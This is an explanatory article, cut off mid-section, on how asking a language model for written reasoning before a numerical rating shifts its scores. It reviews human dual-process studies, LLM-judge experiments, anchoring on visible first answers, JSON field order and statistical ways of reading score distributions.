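# Immediate and reasoned scores: does written reasoning change how a language model rates events?

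## The two scores and where the comparison comes from

People increasingly use language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to rate essays, products, forecasts and events. An event rating is a number that a model gives to a described event for how good, acceptable or likely it is. Suppose a town closes its only library for a year to repair the roof. A user describes the closure to a model and asks how good it is for the residents, from 0 to 100, with only a number as the answer. The model answers 35. The user then asks the same question in a new conversation, but requests a paragraph of reasons before the number. This time the model writes a few sentences about lost study space, a van that will lend books in the meantime and the danger of a leaking roof, and ends with 48.

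The 35 is an immediate score, the rating a model gives before writing any reasoning. The 48 is a reasoned score, the rating it gives after writing out reasoning about the same event. The shift is the reasoned score minus the immediate score, here +13 points. The question is whether written reasoning changes a model's ratings in some regular way and, if so, whether the new ratings are better. The answer matters for computation as well as accuracy, since a paragraph takes far more computation than a number and some evaluations involve many thousands of events. One pair of scores cannot answer the question, because the same model, asked twice for just a number, might well have returned 35 and then 41.

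### How a model produces each score

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short number is usually one token or a few. To produce the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible token. The model then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

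A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the last layer gives token i the raw value zᵢ, the probability of that token is exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T evens out the probabilities, while lowering it close to 0 concentrates nearly all of the probability on the most likely token. By convention, the program always picks that token when T is exactly 0. A model's score distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible ratings, and a sampled answer is one draw from that distribution.

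When the model writes the rating first, it computes the rating in one pass through its layers, or in a few passes if the number is several tokens long. Those layers may process the event extensively, but the model has no written intermediate steps to draw on. A reasoned score is written after such steps. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, point out that a model re-reads the whole context, including its own earlier words, for each new token. The written reasoning can therefore work as an external short-term memory, like a notepad used for a long sum.

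The immediate score is a draw from p(score | question). For the reasoned score, the model first draws reasons from p(reasons | question), then draws a score from p(score | question, reasons), so chance enters twice. For example, the model may give the library a lower score if its reasons focus on children with nowhere to do their homework than if they focus on the roof.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes step by step before its answer. A user can ask for one in the prompt. Some providers also offer a reasoning mode, which makes the model reason before its visible reply. So a bare number given in this mode is not an immediate score.

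*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) offers a tentative explanation of why a chain of thought tends to help: the path from question to answer becomes longer, each step along it is smaller, and the correct answer becomes more probable at every step. The explanation takes for granted that a correct answer exists. The text before a rating also alters the probabilities of the possible numbers, but it is less clear what they should converge on. (Whether the stated reasons are what moved the number, or merely fit a score the model would have given anyway, is a separate problem.)

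### How good, how acceptable, how likely

A user might ask the model how good the library closure is for the residents, how acceptable it is for the council to close the building without consulting them, or how likely the library is to reopen within the year. Only the last of these three ratings can be checked against an outcome, and a single outcome proves little. If the model gave a 70% chance of reopening and the library stays closed, 70% may still have been a sensible estimate. A proper check needs many forecasts, to see whether roughly seven in ten of the events rated at 70% happened.

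There is no such date for the other two ratings, goodness and acceptability. Researchers can compare a model's ratings with people's, but this only measures agreement with those particular people, who often disagree among themselves. Researchers can also partly check the ratings for consistency. A model that rates a two-year closure as better for residents than a one-year closure, with the same repairs and costs, has very probably made a mistake. But most shifts don't involve a contradiction like this. If a goodness rating moves from 35 to 48, the change alone doesn't show which number is more reliable.

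### Fast and slow thinking in people

The idea of comparing a first answer with a considered one comes from psychology. Dual-process theories, reviewed in Capraro's *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), explain people's choices as the interplay of fast, intuitive processing and slow, deliberative processing. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for these. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once as the price of the ball, but the right answer is five cents.

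Thompson, Turner and Pennycook introduced the two-response experiment in 2011 to separate the two kinds of response. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. The design depends on the first answer being immediate, which an instruction to be quick may not ensure. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore ran the experiment in four versions: with instructions only, with a three-second deadline, with a pattern of dots to hold in memory, and with both the deadline and the dots. Their logic and probability problems included "conflict" items, on which the tempting answer was wrong.

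People changed their answer on only about 11% of the conflict trials. When their final answer was correct, their first answer had also been correct in 75% of cases on the probability problems and 88% on the logic problems. Bago and De Neys concluded that people can often reach the right answer by intuition alone.

People may also rarely change their answers because they are reluctant to abandon one they have just given. Capraro treats this pressure towards consistency as the main conceptual limitation of the method, and suggests adding a control group that answers only once, after free reflection. If the main group's second answers are closer to its first answers than the control group's answers are, giving a first answer probably made people less willing to change.

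In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) included such a group and collected numerical ratings, whereas most earlier work had collected choices. Participants rated their agreement with short arguments about climate change from 0 to 100. One group rated each argument within 28 seconds while remembering a dot pattern, then rated it again without either constraint. The control group rated each argument only once, also without the constraints. The second ratings were anchored to the first, so the researchers mainly compared the hurried first ratings with the control group's ratings.

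On arguments against human-caused warming, free reflection lowered agreement by about 8 points among people who already accepted that humans are changing the climate, and raised it by 10 to 13 points among people who denied it. An average over everyone would have hidden much of this effect because the two groups moved in opposite directions. Reflection brought people's ratings closer to what they already believed, rather than generally closer to the scientific consensus. On arguments in favour of human-caused warming, reflection made no significant difference for either group.

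These were ratings of arguments, whereas an experiment on restaurant visits comes closer to rating events. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a good or a bad meal out. Some gave a score from 1 to 5 before writing a review, and others wrote the review first. In the second experiment, good meals averaged 4.76 when the score came first and 4.31 when the review came first. Bad meals averaged 1.69 and 2.01, respectively. Writing first seems to have moved scores towards the middle of the scale.

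Each person followed only one order, so reluctance to revise an earlier score cannot explain the difference, but the design also cannot show how much any one person's score would have changed. The size of the difference is less certain than its direction, which was the same in both experiments. For good meals in their first experiment, Wang and colleagues report a mean of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.92, but scores between 1 and 5 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.74.

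*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports a third pattern. In two of its studies, people read short descriptions of someone's reasoning style and rated how good that person was at reasoning from 0 to 10, first under time pressure and then after reflection. Ratings after reflection tended to be somewhat lower, most clearly for people described as often wrong, though the overall drop was not statistically significant in one of the two studies. The same kinds of reasoner were rated higher under time pressure and after reflection.

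So reflection moved human ratings towards prior beliefs in one setting, towards the middle of the scale in another and slightly downwards in a third. These results don't support a general rule that a model's reasoned scores should be higher, lower or more moderate than its immediate ones.

### The first tests on models

Researchers first applied this comparison to language models using problems with right answers. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 variations on puzzles of the bat-and-ball type and gave them to a series of OpenAI models at temperature 0. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task was to work out when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting.

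GPT-3-davinci-003, a model long since superseded, gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of the puzzles. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to use algebra, it wrote out its working every time, and tempting errors fell to 29%. Correct answers rose less than half as much, from 5% to 28%, while other errors rose from 15% to 43%.

They also tested the effect of removing written reasoning. ChatGPT-4 normally wrote out its reasoning on most of the puzzles and solved 95% of them. When told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, it still solved 88%. The benefit of written steps thus depended heavily on the model. The weaker model, GPT-3-davinci-003, could also improve without them. Showing it two solved examples beforehand raised its accuracy on one type of puzzle from 2% to 92%.

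The arrangement has since become an engineering technique. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026), a small model is instructed to answer immediately without reasoning, and then looks for evidence and reconsiders its answer. *When to Think Deeply* (2026) describes a system that gives a short answer first, then uses signals such as the model's confidence to decide whether slower reasoning is needed. Both methods are for questions that have a correct answer.

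These results are hard to apply to event ratings. Each puzzle was built around one known trap, so the researchers could sort every answer into correct, tempting or otherwise wrong. A rating of 48 for the library closure cannot be sorted this way. If Hagendorff and colleagues had seen only that the answers changed, without knowing which were right, they would have observed a very large effect of reasoning but could not have told the improvements from the new mistakes. Anyone who studies shifts in ratings of how good or how acceptable an event is faces roughly the same problem. The experiment also did not take two numerical ratings of the same event from a model, so it bears on the question only indirectly.

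Reasoning can also change which considerations affect a judgment, without correcting any error. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about their reasons made people's choices in moral dilemmas more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Whether that is an improvement depends on one's view of ethics.

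A reasoned score may look more trustworthy than it is, both to people and to a model acting as judge, because it follows a paragraph of reasons. De Neys and Raoelison found that participants rated slow, careful thinkers above quick ones even when both had the same stated record of accuracy. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 showed the same preference when given the same descriptions.

The words "fast" and "slow" also need care. Hagendorff and colleagues say they do not mean to equate how models work with human thought, and *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) calls step-by-step output System 2 thinking only "metaphorically speaking". A model that writes out reasons still predicts one token after another by the same procedure, rather than switching to a second system, and takes longer because there are more tokens. An instruction to reply with a number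 limits what the model writes down, which is different from limiting a person's capacity to deliberate with deadlines and memory tasks.

Experiments on people also differ from those on models because a person generally remembers their first answer, whereas an experimenter can ask a model for the second score in a new conversation that doesn't include the first. If an earlier answer remains in the conversation, it can still influence a later one.

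## How to ask for both scores, and how the order affects them

An experimenter can ask for both scores for the library closure in four main ways. These differ in what the model can read when it writes the second score, and in what changes between the two scores besides the reasoning. Every request in the sample prompts below begins with the same text: "A town will close its only library for a year to repair the roof. How good is this for the residents, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good)?" Only the instruction after it changes.

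### Four ways to get two scores

The cheapest way is to ask for everything in one reply:

> Give a score. Then write a paragraph of reasons. Then give a final score, which can be the same or different.

Asking for a first score, then reasons, then a final score in one reply keeps the prompt, the model and its settings the same for both scores. But the final score follows both the first score and the reasons, so the experimenter can't tell which of them it depends on. The first score may also shape the reasons. A model that has just written 35 may go on to give reasons that justify 35, and those are unlikely to lead to a final score of 48. Even the first score isn't entirely independent of the request for reasons, because that request is already in the prompt.

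The second design spreads the request over two turns of one conversation. The first message ends with "Reply with only a number." Once the model has answered, the experimenter sends a follow-up:

> Now write a paragraph of reasons and rate the same event again from 0 to 100. The score can stay the same or change.

Here the model gives its first score before any message has mentioned reasons. But that score is still in the context when the model gives the second one. People tend to repeat a question when they doubt the answer, so the model may also treat the follow-up as a hint that 35 was wrong.

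The third design uses two separate conversations. One ends with "Reply with only a number." The other ends with:

> Write a paragraph of reasons, then give the score on the last line. Do not give a number before that.

The last sentence is meant to keep the model from giving its verdict first and then defending it. Neither score can influence the other, as long as no memory feature carries text between conversations. The experimenter can repeat each request as often as needed, and has to, because each score now has its own random variation.

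The two requests also differ in wording. Asking for reasons may suggest that the question is difficult or controversial, which could change the score before the model has done any reasoning. To check this, the experimenter can add another conversation that asks for the score first and the reasons afterwards. That request has nearly the same wording, but the model gives its score before it has written any reasons that could affect it.

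The fourth design keeps the prompt the same and changes only whether the model's reasoning mode is on. The experimenter sends a prompt ending in "Reply with only a number" with the mode off, then sends it again in a new conversation with the mode on. The visible reply is just a number both times.

However, switching a model's reasoning on or off may change more than whether it reasons. The provider may have trained the model to answer differently in each mode, or may fix the temperature in one of them, and the amount of reasoning varies between providers. Some models have a low reasoning setting but no way to turn reasoning off, so a score at that setting still follows brief reasoning. Providers may also hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so outsiders can't check what the model considered.

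Separate conversations are probably the best default for measuring a shift. Reasoning mode is a good second test because it has different weaknesses. If both designs give about +13 for the library, the shift is unlikely to come from the wording of the request or from the training for one mode. The single reply and the two-turn conversation instead measure how far a model revises a number it has already given. That can be the right thing to measure, for example when studying what happens after a user receives a 35 and asks for an explanation.

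Every design needs to use the same version of the model throughout. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to label political statements as true or false, and its accuracy was 66.5%. With the same prompt, the next version of GPT-4 had an accuracy of 56.0%. An experimenter who collected immediate scores before such an update and reasoned scores after it could easily mistake the effect of the update for an effect of reasoning.

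### The pull of a visible first answer

Anchoring on the first answer means that a visible earlier answer pulls a later one toward it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured this with an experiment that involved removing the first answer from the record, which would be impossible with people.

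The researchers asked models which of two numbers was a city's latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The model replied with a letter. A second message then gave invented advice, attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or gave no information. In half of the conditions the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

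The table gives the share of final answers that differed from the first answer, in this experiment and several variations on it.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o, uninformative advice only | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| o1-preview, all types of advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
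| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Uninformative advice is the most useful case for planning to collect two scores, because the second message adds no new information. In this case, GPT-4o changed its choice about a third of the time when its first answer was hidden, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. It almost never did so when the answer was visible. Gemma 3 12B never changed a visible answer, and the averages for the other conditions imply that it changed about 12% of hidden ones. Showing the first answer therefore suppressed variation that would otherwise have occurred. If a model repeats a score of 35 in a second turn, it may look sure of that score even though it might have given 41 in a new conversation.

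The researchers also calculated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for the two options. Across all types of advice, a visible first answer raised Gemma 3 12B's final confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test whether the model was simply copying the earlier letter, the researchers gave it a very easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, so it was still processing the question. The experiment with invented cities tested another explanation, that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model. The researchers put all the latitudes in the prompt too, and the effect remained.

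The effect disappeared when the second message attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed visible answers about as often as hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from consistency with the model's own choice, and call it a choice-supportive bias.

This is good evidence that attribution matters, but the reason is less certain. The new message also told the model that the accuracy of the earlier answer was unknown, which is a reason to give it less weight. The experiment also used two options rather than a 100-point scale, where an earlier number might pull a later one towards it whoever supplied it. So an experimenter can't assume that presenting the 35 as someone else's rating would stop it from affecting the model's score.

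None of these experiments asked for written reasons or ratings of events, so we can only infer how they bear on the shift. Still, it seems safe to infer that a second score may understate the effect of reasoning when the model can see its first. If separate conversations give 35 and 48, a two-turn conversation might give 35 and 40. In the climate experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, people's second ratings were anchored to their first in much the same way. Reasoning may not remove this anchoring, since o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it replies, also kept its answers more often when it could see them.

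Advice that opposed the first answer instead reduced confidence in it, and by much more than it should have. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses option a. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, confidence in b should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule requires. Even with its first answer visible, GPT-4o changed that answer in 83.8% of cases after opposing advice.

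A follow-up such as "Are you sure? Think again" may therefore change the score just by implying disagreement. Seeing the first answer has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. A neutral follow-up helps, and so does a control conversation in which the second message is "Rate the same event again. Reply with only a number." If the score changes as much in the control as it does after a paragraph of reasons, the reasons probably didn't cause the change.

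### Reasons before the score or after it

Several studies avoid the problem by asking for only one score and varying whether the reasons come before or after it. They give indirect evidence about the shift, because most of them concern ratings of texts, not events. The studies from 2023 and 2024 also used models that providers have since replaced, so their results show that the order can matter but are a poor guide to how much it matters in current models.

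Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four versions of OpenAI's GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for faults such as repetition and contradiction, from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). Each model rated every set ten times in each of several reply formats. The formats used JSON, a way of writing data as labelled fields, and the main comparison swapped the order of the "score" and "reasons" fields.

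The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.13 when it gave only a score, 3.26 when it gave the score and then reasons, and 5.34 when it gave the reasons first. The first two averages are nearly equal, as expected if reasons written after the score don't affect it. Putting the reasons first made the model harsher by about two points, on a scale where 10 was the worst rating. Both versions of GPT-3.5 also became harsher. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 did not, averaging 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

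With that later version, asking for reasons apparently changed the score even before the model had written any, so the first number in a single reply may not be a clean immediate score. The average score rose from 6.74 to 7.69 when the format asked for reasons after the score. In a second set of formats, which gave the model a sample reply to imitate, the same request lowered the average from 8.18 to 7.55.

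The ratings may be harsher because the main format included an instruction to "point out the issues" in the reasons. A model that wrote its reasons first would then have a list of faults in its context when it rated their severity. But this can't be the whole explanation, because one GPT-3.5 version's score rose from 5.49 to 7.66 in the formats with a sample reply, where the instruction was only to give reasons for the rating.

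The prompt also contained rules, such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the order made less difference. Perhaps writing the reasons first led the models to apply the rules more fully. The researchers deliberately didn't compare the scores with human ratings, so we can't tell whether 5.34 is a better score than 3.26.

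Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in another dialogue study, *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*. Writing an analysis first made their model's ratings more generous, whereas giving reasons had made most of the GPT models' ratings more severe. They asked Falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model, to rate users' satisfaction with a dialogue system from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or below as unsatisfactory. When the model gave its rating first, it classified nearly every dialogue as unsatisfactory, including all but 1% of the satisfactory ones. When it wrote an analysis first, it correctly classified 39% of the satisfactory dialogues and still identified 86% of the unsatisfactory ones.

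The analysis-first version did better on 12 of the 14 measures that Jia and colleagues used. They computed most of the measures from the same satisfactory-or-not labels, so the measures tend to rise and fall together, and the result is less decisive than the count suggests. The rank correlation with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement on the order) improved from 0.10 to 0.23, which is still weak. The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to examine, including the user's goal and the user's feedback, and the rating-first prompt did not, so some of the improvement may come from that guidance rather than from the order.

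In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues collected truthfulness ratings, which are closer in form to event ratings. They asked GPT-4 to rate political statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and compared the results with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In one prompt, they told the model not to explain its score. In another, they asked for the score and then an explanation. In a third, they asked for a thorough analysis before the score and told the model not to begin with a number. This is essentially the design with separate conversations.

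Scores above 50 counted as "true" and scores below it as "false". On the LIAR dataset, a standard collection of such statements, accuracy was 64.9% for bare scores and 68.4% with the analysis first. With the next version of GPT-4, accuracy was 62.9% when the score came before the analysis and 64.9% when it came after. Putting the analysis first also did better than bare scores on the other datasets tested, by less than one point to five points.

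None of this shows how far the scores moved, only whether they crossed 50. A statement that goes from 49 to 51 counts as a reversal, while one that goes from 10 to 45 counts as unchanged. The analysis may also have improved accuracy on LIAR just by making GPT-4 lower all its scores. GPT-4's bare scores were too high overall, and when the researchers moved the dividing line from 50 to 71, accuracy rose to 68.2% without any reasoning. Lowering all the scores would have much the same effect as raising the line. The accuracy figures don't show whether the analysis did this or helped GPT-4 to judge individual statements.

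The most recent of these studies, *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (Tseng, Akgun and Liu, 2026), used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and examined whether vague instructions might explain bad scores instead. The model rated statistics questions that students answer before they study a topic. It rated several qualities on three levels, including openness (how free a student is to construct an answer) and depth (how demanding the thinking is). The researchers compared an immediate score with one that followed written reasons, under both their original rubric (the description of each level) and a revised one with explicit decision rules. The table shows how often the model's rating matched a human instructor's.

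| Quality and rubric | Score at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Openness, original rubric | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Openness, revised rubric | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Depth, original rubric | 70.5% | 87.0% |
| Depth, revised rubric | 95.0% | 95.0% |

A clearer rubric helped more than written reasons did. Under the original rubric, GPT-5.1 tended to rate a question as closed if it seemed to have one right answer, even when students had to explain it in their own words. Reasoning did little to correct this misreading. With the clearer rubric, reasoning further improved the ratings of openness but not those of depth.

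With the original rubric, the model's immediate openness ratings averaged 0.66 of a level below the human ratings, and its reasoned ratings averaged 0.37 below. If the human ratings were the same in both comparisons, reasoning raised the model's average by roughly 0.3 of a level on a three-level scale.

The experiment has three limitations. The reasons-first prompt gave the model extra steps, such as listing the different answers a student might plausibly give, so it tested guided reasoning rather than reasons alone. Each rubric also guided the writing of its questions, so the two rubrics were applied to different sets of questions. Finally, GPT-5.1 can reason before its visible reply, and Tseng and colleagues don't report that setting, so their direct scores may not have been fully immediate.

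### Why the results differ

One study found that a model's scores agreed more closely with human graders' scores when it gave the score before the explanation. Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, trained a small model to grade school essays on qualities such as organization and word choice, and to explain each grade. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The average across qualities was 0.711 with the score first and 0.682 with the explanation first.

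The training probably accounts for this. The researchers gave a larger model the human graders' scores and had it write an explanation for each one, then trained the small model on these scores and explanations. Every explanation in the training data therefore justified a score that was already known. When the small model has to write the explanation first, it must imitate such a justification before it has produced a score, and an error in the explanation can carry over to the score.

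Explanations were still useful during training, since a version of the small model that learned to give scores alone reached only 0.664. The best version wrote its scores before its explanations, so its explanation of an essay could not have contributed to that essay's score, and the benefit must have come from what the model learned in training. This is little evidence of how a general-purpose model behaves when it is simply prompted for reasons, and it doesn't contradict the other studies.

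It is harder to explain why ratings in the two dialogue studies shifted in opposite directions, but the starting points were very different. Falcon's immediate ratings were almost all at the unfavourable end, so nearly any change had to be upward. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 began with mild ratings and had more room to become severe, while the November version already averaged above 7. The content of the reasons probably matters too. The GPT models' instructions focused on problems, and most of these models rated the problems as more serious after writing about them. GPT-5.1 had to list the possible answers to a question, and then rated the questions as more open.

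The wording of the request for reasons may therefore affect the score. A prompt that asks for "your concerns about the library closure" will probably lead to a lower rating than one that asks for "the main effects on residents", even if both ask for the reasons first. The neutral wording is better for measuring how much reasoning shifts the score. An experimenter can also insert ready-made reasons before the score to separate the effect of their content from the effect of writing them.

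### Asking for intuition

Some prompts ask for an immediate score by naming a way of thinking, such as "answer from intuition" or "go with your first instinct". If these words only shorten the reply, "Reply with only a number" is enough. If they also change the score, comparing it with a reasoned score mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of written reasoning.

Research on training suggests that an intuitive style can involve more than brevity. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) compiled 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive "System 1" answer and a deliberate "System 2" answer. They adjusted the two kinds of answer to almost the same average length, 82 and 84 tokens, then trained copies of two small open models to prefer one kind or the other.

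On standard tests, the deliberate copy of Llama 3 trained with one method solved 94.4% of a set of simple arithmetic problems, and the intuitive copy solved 77.2%. The intuitive copy did better on a set of commonsense questions, with 68.2% correct compared to 60.9%. A second training method produced the same pattern with much smaller gaps. The deliberate copies also used words like "might" and "possibly" more often, and gave lower probabilities to the tokens they wrote. On commonsense questions, the intuitive copy gave a definite answer more often.

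The length of the training answers can't explain these differences. But the deliberate copies wrote longer replies in the later part of the test, so the test did not fully separate the effects of style and length. Training a model on thousands of answers is also a much stronger intervention than adding a phrase to a prompt.

The word "intuitive" has a special meaning in this work, too, because an "intuitive" answer can include written reasons. One System 1 answer is a several-sentence argument that a fasting diet must be effective because celebrities endorse it. A rating that follows such an argument, however weak, is a reasoned score, even if the model was told to answer intuitively.

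*Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning* (Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the phrase itself. In its two-response experiment, 60 people judged how well a conclusion followed from a premise, on six levels from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true". The share of answers in the "more likely to be true" category fell by 11 percentage points between the hurried first round and the considered second one.

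The researchers then gave the same problems to several models with two kinds of prompt. The basic prompt asked for one option and nothing else. The second prompt also described a personality and told the model to pick the first answer it thought of. On the six-level version, answers to the second prompt matched the spread of human answers at least as well as answers to the basic prompt, and for some models much better.

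Both kinds of prompt allowed a reply of only one option, so reply length can't explain the improvement. However, the personality description and the "first answer" instruction always appeared together, and no prompt told the models to deliberate. The researchers compared the same set of model answers with both the hurried and the considered human answers. Their results therefore can't show what the "first answer" instruction contributed.

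Asking a model to "answer from intuition" may also lead it to predict what an intuitive person would say, because it has learned so much about human intuition. When Nighojkar and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the bat-and-ball problem, it gave the tempting answer, the correct answer and an account of how psychologists use the puzzle. For the library, a model might give a low number because people's first reaction to a closed library is dismay, and that number may differ from the score it gives when asked for a number alone.

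A fairly simple experiment could settle this for a given model. With reasoning mode off, the experimenter asks for only a number in three sets of separate conversations. The first set adds nothing to that request, the second adds "go with your first intuition", and the third adds "consider this carefully". Since every reply is a bare number, any reliable difference between these sets comes from the wording. A fourth set asks for written reasons before the number. If "consider this carefully" moves the score as far as written reasons do, the writing may not be needed. Without such a test, the plain instruction to reply with only a number is the better choice for an immediate score.

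### The order of fields in a structured reply

Large evaluations rarely collect free text and usually ask for a structured reply, often in JSON, so that a program can extract the score by its label. The program can do this whether the score comes before or after the reasons, so it is easy to overlook that the order affects the score the model gives. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the order of these two fields alone accounted for the difference between 3.26 and 5.34.

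When the format puts the score before the reasons, the score is close to an immediate one, even though every record also contains a sensible-looking explanation. Someone who reads the records later may assume that the model reasoned before choosing the score. Two teams that use different orders can report different averages for the same events and the same model without noticing why.

The order can also change by accident. Suppose a tool sorts fields alphabetically before it sends the request. The label "reasons" comes before "score" but after "rating", so renaming "score" to "rating" would turn reasoned scores into immediate ones. A tool may also reorder the fields after the reply arrives, so that the saved record doesn't show the order in which the model wrote them.

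It is safest to state the order in the prompt and keep the raw replies, or at least a sample, to confirm which field the model wrote first. The experimenter should also record the reasoning setting, because with reasoning mode on, the model gives a reasoned score even when the format puts "score" first.

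## How to measure a change in the scores

The shift of +13 points for the library closure compares one immediate score with one reasoned score. An experimenter has to choose how to read a score from each condition, and find out how much scores vary within the same condition, before treating the shift as an effect of reasoning. Depending on how the scores are read, the same model can appear to shift by two points on a ten-point scale or by almost nothing.

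### Three ways to read a score

Suppose a model rates an event from 0 to 10. When it answers at once, its score distribution gives a probability of 0.45 to a score of 6, 0.15 to 7 and 0.40 to 8. The simplest reading is the single most likely number, also called the mode, which is 6. Another is the mean of the score distribution. If p(k) is the probability of the rating k, then

mean = Σₖ k × p(k) = (6 × 0.45) + (7 × 0.15) + (8 × 0.40) = 6.95

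The mean depends on every probability, so it changes gradually, while the mode can jump. If the probability of a 6 fell to 0.42 and the probability of an 8 rose to 0.43, the mode would go from 6 to 8, but the mean would rise only from 6.95 to 7.01.

To calculate the mean, the experimenter needs the token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal. (If a rating such as 48 takes two tokens, its probability is the probability of the first token times the probability of the second given the first.) Without the token probabilities, the experimenter can ask the same question in many separate conversations and average the replies. At a temperature of 1, this average approaches 6.95 as the number of replies grows. At a temperature of 0, the model would answer 6 every time, so its replies would look perfectly consistent and hide the 0.40 probability of an 8.

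Reasoned scores need more care because the probabilities just before the final number reflect only one chain of thought. Suppose 60% of the model's chains end at 8 and 40% end at 6. An experimenter who compares a single chain with the immediate mode of 6 will report a shift of +2 if the chain ends at 8 and no shift if it ends at 6. The mean over chains is (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 6) = 7.2, a shift of +0.25 from the immediate mean of 6.95.

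A shift that small takes many replies to detect. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores spread around their mean, is 0.92 for the immediate scores and 0.98 for the reasoned ones. Even with 110 replies in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.25, as large as the shift. Collecting more replies than that for a single event is rarely worthwhile, which is one reason to study many events together.

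### How reasoning narrows the score distribution

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how a chain of thought affects these probabilities. They studied LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare texts, so their evidence on event ratings is indirect. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models as judges on two standard collections of prompts, where each prompt comes with two answers and a record of which one people preferred.

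In the simplest setting, the judge scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 9, either immediately or after a brief explanation. The researchers calculated the score both as a mode and as a mean. The judge earned one point for giving the higher score to the answer that people preferred, and half a point for a tie.

Reasoning narrowed the score distribution in every combination the researchers measured. For GPT-4o on the larger collection, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the nine-point scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.5.

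The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, mainly because the mode produced so many ties. When GPT-4o scored without reasoning, its modes tied on 17% of the pairs in the larger collection, and on those pairs the mean still received 72% of the available points. On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the mode's tie rate rose to 20%, perhaps because the model uses mostly a few round numbers.

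When the researchers used the mean, scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. These cases overlap because they reuse the same four models and many of the same texts. The small models account for most of the gain. In the separate-scores setting on the larger collection, dropping the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%. When the researchers used the mode, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with reasoning. Reasoning also usually helped when judges named the better answer instead of scoring both.

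The researchers suggest that reasoning can hurt because the model commits to one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty. But their method favours this result, because they used one reasoning prompt in each setting and only the single chain that the model produced at temperature 0. They compared the full distribution of immediate scores with the distribution that followed that one chain, and didn't test whether averaging over many chains would restore the lost spread.

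It may well do so. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts for reasoned scores:

total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the chains' means

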